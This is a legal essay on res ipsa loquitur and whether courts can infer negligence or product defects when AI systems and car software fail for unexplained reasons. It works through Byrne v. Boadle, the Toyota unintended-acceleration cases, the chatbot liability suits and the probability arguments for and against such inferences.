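# Res ipsa loquitur and the proof of negligence when an AI system fails for unknown reasons

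## How a court can infer negligence from an accident

Res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") is a rule of tort law that lets a court infer negligence from the nature of an accident, without proof of exactly what the defendant did wrong. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it makes a person or company liable for the harm that results. An English judge first applied the phrase to negligence in 1863, and courts in nearly every US state recognise some form of the rule. Some legal scholars want to use it, or presumptions like it, when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm and nobody can say why.

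A claimant who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach of duty, damages, and a causal connection between the breach and the damages (Abraham, 2013). The claimant also bears the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Breach is often hard to prove. A pedestrian hit by a falling object can easily show the injury, but only the people upstairs know what happened there. The victim of a black-box AI system is in much the same position, because people can see such a system's inputs and outputs but cannot readily establish why it produced a given output. If anyone can find out what went wrong inside the system, it is the company that built or runs it, and sometimes even the company cannot.

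It is easy to confuse three conclusions in such cases: that somebody was careless, that a product was defective, and that the carelessness or defect caused the harm. Res ipsa loquitur began as a way to infer carelessness. Courts usually allow an inference of causation as well, and US courts later developed a separate inference of product defect modeled on the doctrine.

### Byrne v. Boadle

On 18 July 1863 Joseph Byrne was walking along Scotland Road in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from above the shop of Abel Boadle, a flour dealer, and hit him on the shoulder. Byrne sued for £700, according to Webb's history of the case, *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007). He alleged that Boadle's men had lowered the barrel carelessly with a hoist.

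In *Byrne v. Boadle*, as printed in the English Reports, Byrne's witnesses could not say why the barrel fell. One of them, Critchley, testified that it came from Boadle's window, but admitted that he did not see it until it struck Byrne and could not say whether anyone was lowering it by a rope. A second witness saw it falling but did not know how it came to fall. Byrne himself had felt no blow, and the only other witness was a surgeon. The trial judge ruled that there was no evidence of negligence and dismissed the claim, though the jury first fixed the damages at £50 in case a higher court disagreed.

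In the Court of Exchequer that November, Boadle's counsel, Charles Russell, first argued that nothing connected Boadle with the barrel, since the buyer's servant or a stranger might have been lowering it. Chief Baron Pollock, who presided, answered that the court would presume that Boadle's servants were moving Boadle's flour, and that Boadle was free to prove otherwise. "Surmise ought not to be substituted for strict proof", Russell replied. He then argued that, even if Boadle's men had charge of the barrel, nobody had shown that they handled it carelessly, unless the accident was itself the evidence. Pollock replied that there were cases "of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur", and that this seemed to be one.

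Russell was willing to accept that a court could infer negligence where two trains of the same company collide on one line. He would not extend the inference to barrels, since Boadle's men might have been using the utmost care and the best equipment. Baron Bramwell replied that negligence was the likely explanation, because accidents like this have a cause, "and in general that cause is negligence". He added that Byrne had no means of knowing what had happened, while Boadle, who did know, "does not think fit to tell the jury".

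All four judges found for Byrne. Pollock thought it "preposterous" that a man hit by a barrel should have to call witnesses from the warehouse to prove negligence. The fall alone made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for the claimant to win if the defendant offers no answer. The court presumed both that the barrel was in the charge of Boadle's servants and that they had been careless with it. The first presumption is easy to overlook because it is natural to assume that a flour dealer's servants are in charge of his flour.

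### The conditions, and how far control stretches

Kahn and Lopatka (2020), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, trace the American form of the rule to John Henry Wigmore, a scholar of evidence law who proposed three limits on it in 1905. Courts turned them into a checklist. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without someone's negligence, whatever caused it must have been in the defendant's exclusive control, and the claimant must not have caused it by a voluntary act.

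The requirement of exclusive control is meant to connect the negligence with this defendant, and courts have loosened it where a strict reading would defeat that purpose. The best-known example is the California Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra went into hospital to have his appendix out and woke with a pain near his right shoulder, which developed into paralysis and muscle wasting. He could not say who had hurt him or with what. He sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner together, and they objected that he had not shown that any one of them controlled any particular instrument. The court answered that every defendant, or that defendant's employees, had at some time controlled something that might have done the damage, and that this was enough to place on all of them a "burden of initial explanation". A second trial, before a judge without a jury, ended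 in judgment against every defendant, as the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949) records.

*Ybarra* is hard to defend on likelihood alone. Somebody had probably been careless, but that does not mean each nurse and each doctor probably had. The decision rests on Bramwell's second answer, which concerns information. An unconscious patient cannot know what happened, and without the rule the staff could defeat the claim by keeping quiet.

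A court may refuse to infer negligence when another explanation is more likely, as the California Court of Appeal did in *Larson v. St. Francis Hotel* (1948). On 14 August 1945, as San Francisco celebrated the victory over Japan, a heavy armchair struck Beulah Larson on the head while she was walking beside the hotel. The court assumed in her favour that the chair had come from the hotel. But guests have at least partial control of the furniture in their rooms, and the likeliest explanation was that a guest or some other person had thrown it. The hotel could have prevented that only by posting a guard in every room, which the law does not require. Russell had offered a similar explanation in *Byrne*, that a stranger had interfered with the hoist, and lost, but his explanation was merely possible, while the one in *Larson* was the most probable given the celebrations that night.

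The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has abandoned the control requirement in its Restatements, which are influential summaries of US law. Under section 328D of the Second Restatement (1965), the event must be one that would not ordinarily happen without negligence, the evidence must "sufficiently" eliminate other responsible causes, including the conduct of the claimant and third persons, and the negligence must fall within the scope of the defendant's duty to the claimant. Under the single test in section 17 of the Third Restatement (2010), the accident must be of a type that "ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence" of some class of actors, and the defendant must be the "relevant member" of that class.

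Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, welcomed the change. He had once written that whoever first put the rule in terms of exclusive control "should be shot at sunrise". Pylman (2010), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, objects that the new wording reduces the rule to a test of statistical probability and removes the safeguards that tied the defendant to the injury. The objection seems only half right. Beulah Larson would still lose under Section 17, because when an armchair falls from a hotel window through carelessness, the careless person is ordinarily a guest, not the hotel. But Pylman is correct that a court cannot tell from a generalisation about a class what one of its members did on a given day, although every earlier version of the rule had the same limitation.

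### Inference, presumption and burden of proof

In most US states, if the claimant satisfies the conditions, the jury may infer negligence but does not have to. If the defendant offers no evidence, the jury can still find for either side, although Kahn and Lopatka note that the circumstances occasionally point so strongly to negligence that the judge will decide for the claimant. If the defendant offers evidence that it took care, the jury weighs that evidence against the inference, and a defendant that proves it took care wins.

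A few states, including California, apply a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the court must draw unless the other side produces evidence against it. A defendant that produces no such evidence loses, but the burden is fairly light. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025), the state's official jury instruction, the presumption no longer applies once the defendant produces evidence that would support a finding in its favour. The claimant must then prove negligence in the ordinary way, though the jury may still infer it from the same facts. If the defendant's evidence of care persuades the jury, the claim fails.

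Shifting the burden of proof is much harsher on the defendant, which then has to persuade the court that it was not negligent. It loses if it offers no evidence or if its evidence leaves the matter evenly balanced. In 1936 the torts scholar William Prosser found only four states that consistently took this view, and Webb reports that the other two readings have largely absorbed or replaced it.

*Byrne* does not settle which reading is right. Pollock held that if any facts were inconsistent with negligence, "it is for the defendant to prove them", which is consistent with shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. Baron Channell required only evidence that would entitle the claimant to a verdict if the defendant gave no answer.

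Whether the rule should create a presumption or an inference depends on its purpose. As Kahn and Lopatka point out, a presumption makes sense if the aim is to force out information that only the defendant has, because a defendant who stays silent is then more likely to lose. An inference is more fitting if the aim is to reach accurate verdicts on the available evidence. The first aim matters much less now that courts order parties to disclose their evidence before trial. Kahn and Lopatka also consider a crash on a deserted road that kills both driver and passenger. The driver's estate knows no more than the passenger's, yet in their view the better-reasoned decisions still allow the inference. So a defendant's honest ignorance of the cause need not defeat the rule, which is relevant when an AI system fails for unknown reasons.

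A mere inference may not need a doctrine of its own, since juries can rely on circumstantial evidence anyway. The Supreme Court of Canada took this view in 1998 and declared the maxim expired. Kahn and Lopatka suspected that the special jury instruction does some harm by biasing jurors towards claimants. They gave participants three invented cases, some with the instruction and some without. In two of the three, the share of verdicts for the claimant was higher with the instruction, but the results did not establish a bias. There was also no sign that the instruction reduces confusion.

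### The probability behind "ordinarily"

Most versions of the rule require that the accident be of a kind that "ordinarily" does not happen without negligence. The most natural reading is that such accidents are rare when people take care. Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, showed that this reading is a mistake, because the accident may be nearly as rare when people are negligent.

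In an invented example, 10% of 10,000 warehouses are careless. Each year, 10 barrels fall per thousand careless warehouses and 0.01 per thousand careful ones. The 1,000 careless warehouses then have 10 falls a year and the 9,000 careful ones have 0.09, so about 99% of falls happen at careless warehouses. Anyone who knows only that a barrel fell should conclude that the warehouse was careless. The first row of this table shows that case, and the other two change the rates.

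| Falls per 1,000 careless warehouses | Falls per 1,000 careful warehouses | Share of falls from careless warehouses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 500 | 5 | 92% |

In the second row, falls at careful warehouses are as rare as before, at one a year per 100,000 warehouses, but the inference is wrong four times out of five. In the third row, falls are common even with care, yet the inference is sound. The results differ because the ratio between the two rates has changed.

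Kaye's formula, an application of Bayes's theorem, makes this exact. Let P(N) be the probability that the defendant was negligent, judged before taking account of the accident, and let f be the probability of the accident given reasonable care divided by its probability given negligence. The probability of negligence given the accident is then

P(N | accident) = 1 / (1 + f × (1 − P(N)) / P(N)).

A civil claimant needs this to exceed one half, which happens when f is smaller than P(N) / (1 − P(N)). If one defendant in ten is careless, f must be below one ninth, so the accident has to be more than nine times as likely with negligence as without. Kahn and Lopatka mistakenly treat comparing the two accident rates as the same as asking whether the defendant was probably negligent. In the second row of the table, negligence doubles the accident rate, but most falls still come from careful warehouses.

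Judges have also made the cruder mistake of treating an injury's rarity under due care as enough to infer negligence. The Oregon Supreme Court avoided it in *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), where a patient was paralysed from the waist down after surgery to remove a tumour from the back of his chest. The court refused the inference because the test was whether negligence is the more likely cause when such an injury occurs, not whether the injury is rare. Three years later, in *Dacus v. Miller*, the same court considered a patient whose face was partly paralysed after ear surgery. An expert had testified that this would not ordinarily occur with due care, and the court held that this was a sufficient basis for the inference, though the patient lost over the form of the instruction he had requested. Kaye's analysis favours *Brannon*, because the expert in *Dacus* addressed how often the injury occurs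 with due care but not how often it occurs through negligence.

The same arithmetic shows that a defendant can be very likely to have been careless even though the carelessness probably did not cause the accident. Suppose that nine warehouses in ten are careless, but that carelessness raises the rate of falls by only 50%. About 93% of falls then happen at careless warehouses, so breach is very likely. But two thirds of the falls at those warehouses would have happened anyway, so carelessness causes only about 31% of all falls. When the ratio is as large as in the first row, breach and causation are almost equally likely, which is presumably why nobody in *Byrne* separated them.

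Kaye points out that the jury also knows the claimant has brought no direct evidence of negligence. If the claimant could easily have obtained such evidence, its absence suggests that it would not have helped. In his example, a light aircraft disappears in fair weather. The passenger's widow argues that the pilot may have taken on too little fuel, but does not call the airport employee who was dispensing it. She should then have to show a much larger ratio between the two accident rates. If nobody could have obtained better evidence, its absence counts for little.

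A defendant's evidence also changes the probabilities, and Kaye and Twerski disagree about how to treat it. Twerski considers an airliner that crashes during a severe storm, when wind shear might have caused the crash without anyone's fault. The Third Restatement would let a jury weigh the storm. Twerski doubts that a judge should allow this, because jurors cannot rationally compare a generalisation with hard evidence and could only speculate. Kaye considers a similar case, a light aircraft that crashes near a snow squall, and thinks a jury may justifiably find for the claimant, since bad weather may also make a pilot's carelessness more dangerous. Kaye seems right. The storm makes a crash more likely despite good care, which weakens the inference of negligence, but how much depends on how often careless pilots crash in storms, and a jury can hear evidence about that.

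A court can draw this inference without statistics, as in *Byrne*, because everyone has a rough idea of how barrels come to fall out of windows. Jurors know less about surgery, so the New York State Courts' *Res Ipsa Loquitor*, a guide to the state's evidence law, allows an expert to "bridge the gap" between what they know and what physicians know. Most US courts now accept such testimony, though Maryland's do not apply res ipsa loquitur when a claimant needs an expert to prove negligence. An expert can say how often an accident happens with care and without it only if somebody has experience of both, and that experience may not exist yet for a new kind of AI system.

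## Inferring a product defect, and the Toyota cases

Under res ipsa loquitur, a court has to conclude that somebody was careless. A person hurt by a product may have an easier claim, because US law makes manufacturers liable for product defects, meaning flaws in manufacture, design or warnings. In principle a manufacturer is liable even if it took reasonable care, although courts often consider what was reasonable when they judge a design.

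### From careless conduct to a defective product

The newer rule grew out of cases like *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when one burst in her hand. The bottles had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours, so the bottler no longer controlled them. The California Supreme Court still applied res ipsa loquitur, because the bottler had been in control when any negligence would have occurred. That was enough if Escola showed that nobody had damaged the bottle since. The judges did not know whether the bottler had put in too much gas or used flawed glass, but they thought neither would ordinarily happen with due care.

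Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The jury could find against the bottler despite its evidence of careful inspection, which came close to liability without negligence. Traynor wanted the court to say so openly and hold manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. The court adopted that rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, and the accident may have destroyed the evidence. Many courts therefore apply the malfunction doctrine, which lets them infer an unidentified defect from the way a product failed. Under section 3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on products liability (1998), a court may infer that a defect present at the time of sale caused the harm if product defects ordinarily cause incidents of that type and this one did not result solely from something else. This inference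 covers both defect and causation, but not whether the manufacturer was careless.

One of the Institute's illustrations concerns a new car with 300 miles on the odometer. The driver feels something crack below the steering column, the wheel spins to the right and the car hits a wall. An expert blames the steering mechanism and lists four defects that could have caused the accident. The driver may win even though the expert cannot say which of them did. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products*, Selna (2013), a federal judge in California, was impressed by the illustration, although his case involved an older car and much vaguer expert evidence.

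A defect is easiest to infer when the product departs from the maker's own design, which is called a manufacturing defect. A bursting bottle, for example, is itself evidence that something went wrong with that bottle. A design defect runs through the whole product line. Courts in many states look for one by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness and asking whether a safer alternative was feasible. That second question is hard to answer if nobody can say which feature was at fault. Software makes the problem worse because every car of a given model and year normally runs the same code, so a bug in it is usually a design defect.

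Not every state accepts the doctrine. In 2008 a federal court applying Georgia law wrote in *Stanley v. Toyota Motor Sales* that Georgia's courts had "squarely rejected" the idea that a mechanical failure is itself evidence of an original defect. Five years later Selna also had to apply Georgia law.

### The St. John order

On 15 April 2009 Ida Starr St. John, who was 83 according to Claims Journal, stopped her 2005 Toyota Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Columbus, Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake the car "just went wild", and that braking did not stop it. The car crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column at the entrance to the gymnasium. Toyota said she had pressed the accelerator by mistake. She died in 2012, and her estate pursued the claim.

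In a car with an electronic throttle, the accelerator pedal only sends a signal to a computer, which calculates how far to open the throttle. The estate's experts argued that faults in the computer could open the throttle without the driver's input. They had examined the source code and found plenty to criticise, but none of them could identify a fault that had caused this crash.

They did have one promising candidate, a "full-throttle bug" that could reset the throttle from idle to an angle of 84 degrees. Carl Muckenhirn, who found the bug, had conceded that it could be tested but that nobody had done so, apparently because he found it too late. Selna therefore excluded it in his order of 7 October 2013. He did not require tests of the software as a whole, since one expert counted more than 16 million possible combinations of failure.

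The judge let two software experts, Michael Barr and Nigel Jones, describe "task death", in which one of the small programs running side by side in the engine computer stops working. They could not testify that software had caused the crash, because the judge found the link between the many possible causes they had identified and the actual collision "too tenuous". Barr also could not rely on the failure of the program that sets the throttle angle, which the order calls Task X. When Task X dies, the throttle freezes where it is, and St. John's throttle had been at idle.

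Toyota then asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Selna denied it on the design-defect claim. The Camry's computer kept no record of its own software failures. A record showing no failures would have helped Toyota, but without any record, the absence of evidence was "merely inconclusive". Kaye's point about evidence that nobody could have obtained leads to the same conclusion. Selna thought that Georgia's Supreme Court would not make the estate "trace the untraceable".

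Selna relied for this on Georgia cases about manufacturing defects. In the closest case, a tyre had blown out and destroyed the part that might have shown the flaw, and the court refused to adopt a rule that would protect manufacturers whenever a defect destroys the evidence of itself. No published Georgia decision had extended that reasoning to design defects. Federal judges must predict how a state's highest court would rule when state law is unsettled, and Selna predicted that Georgia's would extend it.

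The estate's experts also offered safer designs for comparison, even though the flaw was unidentified. They proposed a system that would have cut the throttle whenever it was open while the driver was braking, and a pump to preserve power assistance to the brakes. Either might have prevented the crash, whatever had opened the throttle. A missing safeguard can be a design defect that experts can describe, even when the fault it should have caught is unknown.

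### The Georgia decisions, and the driver's word

That left *Stanley* and the state decisions behind it. In one, a truck's brakes might have failed because of a defect, a bad repair or a heavy trailer. In another, airbags did not open in a vehicle that had covered 50,000 miles in three years. The claimants lost because they had not ruled out the other explanations. Selna distinguished these cases because the parties agreed there had been a malfunction and disputed its cause, whereas in *St. John* they disputed whether the car had malfunctioned at all. If the jury believed that the driver never touched the accelerator, it would eliminate the one competing cause, and jurors do not need an expert to decide whether she touched it.

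This is only partly convincing. If a jury found that the Camry malfunctioned, the estate would be where the earlier claimants started, with a failure of unknown origin in a used vehicle. One of the estate's own experts was ready to testify about corrosion in the throttle body. Software does not wear out as brakes do, so a software fault in a four-year-old car was probably there when Toyota sold it, which helps the estate. But a jury would first have to conclude that software caused the malfunction, and the judge had barred the experts from saying so.

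Toyota cited another federal decision from Georgia, *Justice v. Ford Motor Co.* (2012), in which the judge faced the same difficulty and dismissed the claim. The expert there would not say that a defect had probably caused a fire, but the claimants wanted jurors with no technical knowledge to conclude from the same evidence that one had. Selna acknowledged that *Justice* would have determined the outcome of the Toyota case if it had been binding. He declined to follow it because it rested on other federal rulings and, in his view, did not reflect what Georgia's own courts had held.

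The case therefore depended heavily on St. John's testimony. Such testimony is weaker than it looks, because a driver who presses the wrong pedal may sincerely believe it is the brake. Suppose, for illustration, that pedal errors cause 20 such crashes for every one caused by a faulty throttle, and that 18 of those 20 drivers honestly report that they were braking, as does the driver with the faulty throttle. Then only one of the 19 reports is correct. If faulty throttles were instead twice as common as pedal errors, about 69% of the reports would be correct. The strength of the testimony therefore depends on the real ratio, which nobody in the case knew.

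The physical evidence did not settle the matter either. The car's recorder showed an impact speed of 44 to 48 mph, slightly below the 51 mph that the estate's reconstruction expert thought possible at full power. He attributed the gap to either braking or a throttle that was not fully open. On summary judgment, a judge must take the driver's testimony as true, so Selna held only that a jury could believe her.

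### Toyota won on negligence

The judge did not infer negligence in the Toyota case, although legal scholars such as Bryan Casey have drawn on the Toyota litigation in arguing for res ipsa loquitur against AI systems. Toyota won summary judgment on the negligence claim because Georgia does not recognise a separate claim for negligent design, and the estate had dropped its argument that Toyota built this particular car badly. The estate could still pursue its claims that the design was defective and that Toyota had failed to warn drivers after repeated complaints.

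Georgia law narrows the gap between a product defect and negligence, because under its test for a design defect the court asks whether the manufacturer "acted reasonably" in choosing the design, given its risks and the cost of reducing them. But the estate did not have to prove that anyone at Toyota was careless, and Selna never considered whether a runaway car is the sort of accident that ordinarily results from negligence. His order is therefore authority for inferring a defect, but it supports an inference of negligence at most by analogy.

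### Bookout and the NASA study

Later that month a jury in Oklahoma City decided a case with much stronger technical evidence. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had accelerated out of control in 2007 and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Schmitz noted in *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death* that Toyota had won its three previous trials over unintended acceleration. This time the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages. On the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's own claims, the jurors found for her on product liability and for Toyota on deceit. They also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, though not with malice.

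Barr was again an expert witness, and he and his team had spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out how a driver could lose control of the throttle. The engine computer ran 24 tasks, and a single corrupted value in its memory could kill one of them, Task X. The accelerator pedal then had no effect, and the throttle could stay open at its last setting. Most of the fail-safes could not help because they were also part of Task X. A separate chip checked the brakes, but if the driver was already braking when the task died, it would act only after the driver had taken their foot fully off the brake pedal, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car. In one road test of a Camry with the task dead, the car ran on for 30 seconds without any fail-safe acting.

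This explanation fitted Bookout's crash better than St. John's, because her car was already moving and a frozen throttle could keep driving it. Barr could not identify the specific software defect with certainty, but he thought a fault in the throttle system was more likely than any other cause. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspections had found no mechanical problem, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. A claimant would try to meet the second condition in section 3 with the same kind of evidence. But Barr could also point to a known mechanism, so *Bookout* is weak support for the idea that a claimant can win without explaining what went wrong inside the software.

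The main evidence on the other side comes from NASA, which examined Toyota's electronic throttles for the federal road-safety regulator. In February 2011 it reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration, but added that the system was too complex to prove that this could not happen. Barr argued that NASA had worked from wrong information. By his account, Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the stack, an area of working memory that can corrupt other data if it overflows, whereas he calculated 94%. NASA also believed that the main processor had hardware protection against corrupted memory, which it lacked, and never received the code for the separate monitoring chip.

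Barr was a witness for the claimants and NASA was not a party, which is a reason to discount some of his criticism. But their findings can be reconciled. NASA looked for a way for an electronic fault to cause a runaway car and did not find one; Barr, with more time and more of the code, described one. His tests show what happens after a software task dies, but not how often tasks die on the road. Without that rate, nobody can say whether software failure or driver error was the more likely cause in a given runaway Camry.

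The courts never had to find out, because Toyota settled with the *Bookout* claimants before the jury set punitive damages and then entered settlement talks over the remaining injury cases. The talks postponed the St. John trial, and most of the remaining cases ended in private settlements. Claims Journal reported that Toyota had already paid about $1.6 billion to settle suits by owners who said their cars had lost value. In 2014 it agreed to pay a further $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation, which concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

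### Is AI software a product?

A claimant can use the malfunction doctrine only against the maker or seller of a product. A Camry is a product and its throttle software is part of it, so AI that controls a car or a surgical robot should qualify with little difficulty. A chatbot is harder to classify as a product, because the Restatement on products liability defines a product chiefly as tangible personal property, and the Georgia statute in *St. John* covers property "sold as new".

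The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character A.I. app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) took her allegations as true, as it had to at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed. It treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The alleged defects included the lack of any age check.

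Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the court's distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would hold that online services are never products. His objection to the distinction seems overstated for a missing age check, which is easy to separate from anything a chatbot writes, but it is much more persuasive for an unexplained failure. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and nobody can find out why, the only visible sign of a defect is the advice itself, which may well count as an idea or expression. Garcia could point to particular features of the app and did not need the malfunction doctrine. A claimant who does need it would have more trouble with the distinction.

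Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI systems an approach they first applied to social media. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open and notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits. The second reading is safer because, although the judge called the app a product for some purposes, a preliminary ruling by one trial court does not bind others.

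Later cases have not resolved the question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in negligence for addictive features that harmed young users. The court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In February Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, had ordered that lawsuits against OpenAI in California be coordinated. There were twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. Despite the order's title, coordinating the cases did not require a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. In May Google asked a federal court to dismiss a similar suit, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability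 claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should let judges resolve such questions by gradually developing general legal principles. The Toyota order is a fair example of this, since Selna adapted a rule about burst tyres to software. But judges can develop the law only in cases that reach them, and the parties settled *Bookout* and *Garcia* before any appeal court could rule. If courts eventually decide that a chatbot is a service, people harmed by one will have to prove negligence, and when the failure is unexplained, the nearest substitute for the malfunction doctrine will be res ipsa loquitur.

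## Applying res ipsa loquitur to AI systems

Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that a court can infer negligence from what a robot did, so a person hurt by one does not have to read its software. Similarly, Byrne did not have to see inside Boadle's warehouse to prove that somebody there had been careless. Many legal scholars expect negligence law to struggle with AI because a claimant would have to find the mistake in millions of lines of code, but Casey replies that they have overlooked this kind of inference.

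### The Cruise car and Casey's proposal

Casey's main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was travelling at 12 mph in the middle lane of a one-way street when it began to move left. Oscar Nilsson, who was riding his motorcycle between lanes behind it, accelerated into the space it was leaving. Then a minivan slowed down, the gap on the left closed, and the car returned to the middle lane and knocked Nilsson over. The safety driver did not intervene. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking on the right when it was unsafe.

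Nilsson sued General Motors the following month, alleging that the car itself drove "in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane". Most scholars had expected such claims to allege a product defect instead. The case soon settled, so no court ruled on Nilsson's theory.

Casey thinks cases like this will be easier to resolve than ordinary crashes, because a self-driving car must sense its surroundings and so keeps a detailed record of them. Even a driver-assistance system can supply useful evidence. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck that had turned across its path. The truck driver's account implied that Brown was doing more than 85 mph. The car's log showed that it was going 74 mph and that Brown had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which he should have been holding it.

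Logs like these are excellent evidence of what happened, but they may not show why. Everyone in *Byrne* knew that the barrel had fallen, but a better record of its fall would not have shown what Boadle's men were doing upstairs.

Casey sorts accidents into four types, according to whether only robots were involved and whether the evidence of cause is clear. If the cause is clear, ordinary legal analysis is enough, whether or not a human was involved. If a robot harms a person for no clear reason, and the person was not solely to blame, res ipsa loquitur becomes a way to make the manufacturer disclose information. A manufacturer with no evidence to clear itself may have to pay. Casey expects the remaining type, unexplained collisions between robots, to be very rare and thinks the companies involved, not the victims, would mostly bear the cost of litigating them.

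The pressure on manufacturers would be weaker than this suggests. As Casey acknowledges, most states treat res ipsa loquitur as a permissible inference, so a jury may find for a manufacturer that explains nothing. And a manufacturer that does not know why its system failed cannot explain the failure. Casey would let juries put the loss on manufacturers in that case too, because they are best placed to bear it. But that is an argument for strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Casey opposes strict liability partly because it would make companies pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and some unexplained failures may be accidents of that kind.

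### The evidence from California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions. Casey counts at least 120 reports between 2014 and September 2018, of which 86 involved a vehicle in autonomous mode. The vehicle was at fault in two of the 86. Casey finds no sign that any of them had gone to trial, and concludes that inference from the vehicles' records already works.

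These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A human was to blame in almost all of the 86 collisions, and Casey's examples include drivers who ran into the back of a self-driving car at a stop sign or a red light. Investigators can easily assign blame in such cases without understanding any software. It is harder to infer a company's carelessness when its vehicle fails for no apparent reason, and two cases are far too few to show that investigators can do it. The companies also wrote the reports. Casey concedes that none of these cases was formally decided under res ipsa loquitur, and describes them as informal versions of it.

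Court decisions do not fill the gap. Casey writes that jurors in the federal Toyota litigation applied res ipsa loquitur, but the jury verdict came from *Bookout*, and Judge Selna rejected the negligence claim in the federal case. Dickinson (2026) also presents the federal order as a success for res ipsa loquitur and uses it as the leading example for automated driving. A closer precedent is *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), in which, according to Casey, a California appeal court applied the doctrine to an airliner's autopilot. But 1960s autopilots followed fixed rules, whereas many AI systems learn their behaviour from data.

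Casey also states the rule in the Restatement's words for product defects, asking whether the accident "ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect", while calling it a negligence rule. The justification is that design defect and negligence are much the same in most states. This is a fair point about manufacturers, but it does not help a patient who sues a hospital for using a diagnostic system carelessly, or a user whose chatbot is legally a service rather than a product, because those claimants need an inference about somebody's conduct.

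Dickinson makes the more modest claim that the doctrine is one of several tools judges already have. Others include strict liability and leaving the loss with the victim, who could insure against it. But Dickinson describes res ipsa loquitur as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, which would make it much more powerful than it is in most states.

### Careful developers' systems also fail

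A system that learns from data will make some mistakes however careful its developers are. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, calls such errors "statistical certainties" built into the technology. This makes it hard to show that the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence, as res ipsa loquitur requires.

Kaye's method shows how serious this problem is. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, people use every developer's system equally often, and careless developers' systems fail 20 times per million uses while careful developers' systems fail 8 times. These numbers and those in the other two rows of the table are invented.

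| Careless developers | Failures per million uses, careless | Failures per million uses, careful | Failures that come from careless developers | Failures caused by carelessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 8 | 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 71% | 43% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.1 | 85% | 83% |

In the first row, carelessness more than doubles the failure rate, yet a court that inferred negligence from a failure would usually be wrong. In the second row, where half of all developers are careless, the developer was probably negligent, but the negligence probably did not cause the harm. The last column is lower because 8 of every 20 failures in careless developers' systems would have happened anyway. When one developer in ten is careless, Kaye's threshold of nine times the failure rate is enough only for breach. Carelessness must multiply the rate by more than eleven to be the probable cause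 as well.

The third row shows how a claimant can answer the objection. Some failures are so gross, or so easy to prevent, that careful developers almost never let them happen. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) mentions a system that learned from medical records to rate the risk of patients with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them more intensive care, so they had done better. A chest physician who reviewed the ratings would probably have spotted the mistake. If a hospital sent an asthmatic patient home on the advice of such a system, a court could reasonably suspect that nobody had done a basic check. If the same hospital's scanner missed an unusual tumour, that would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

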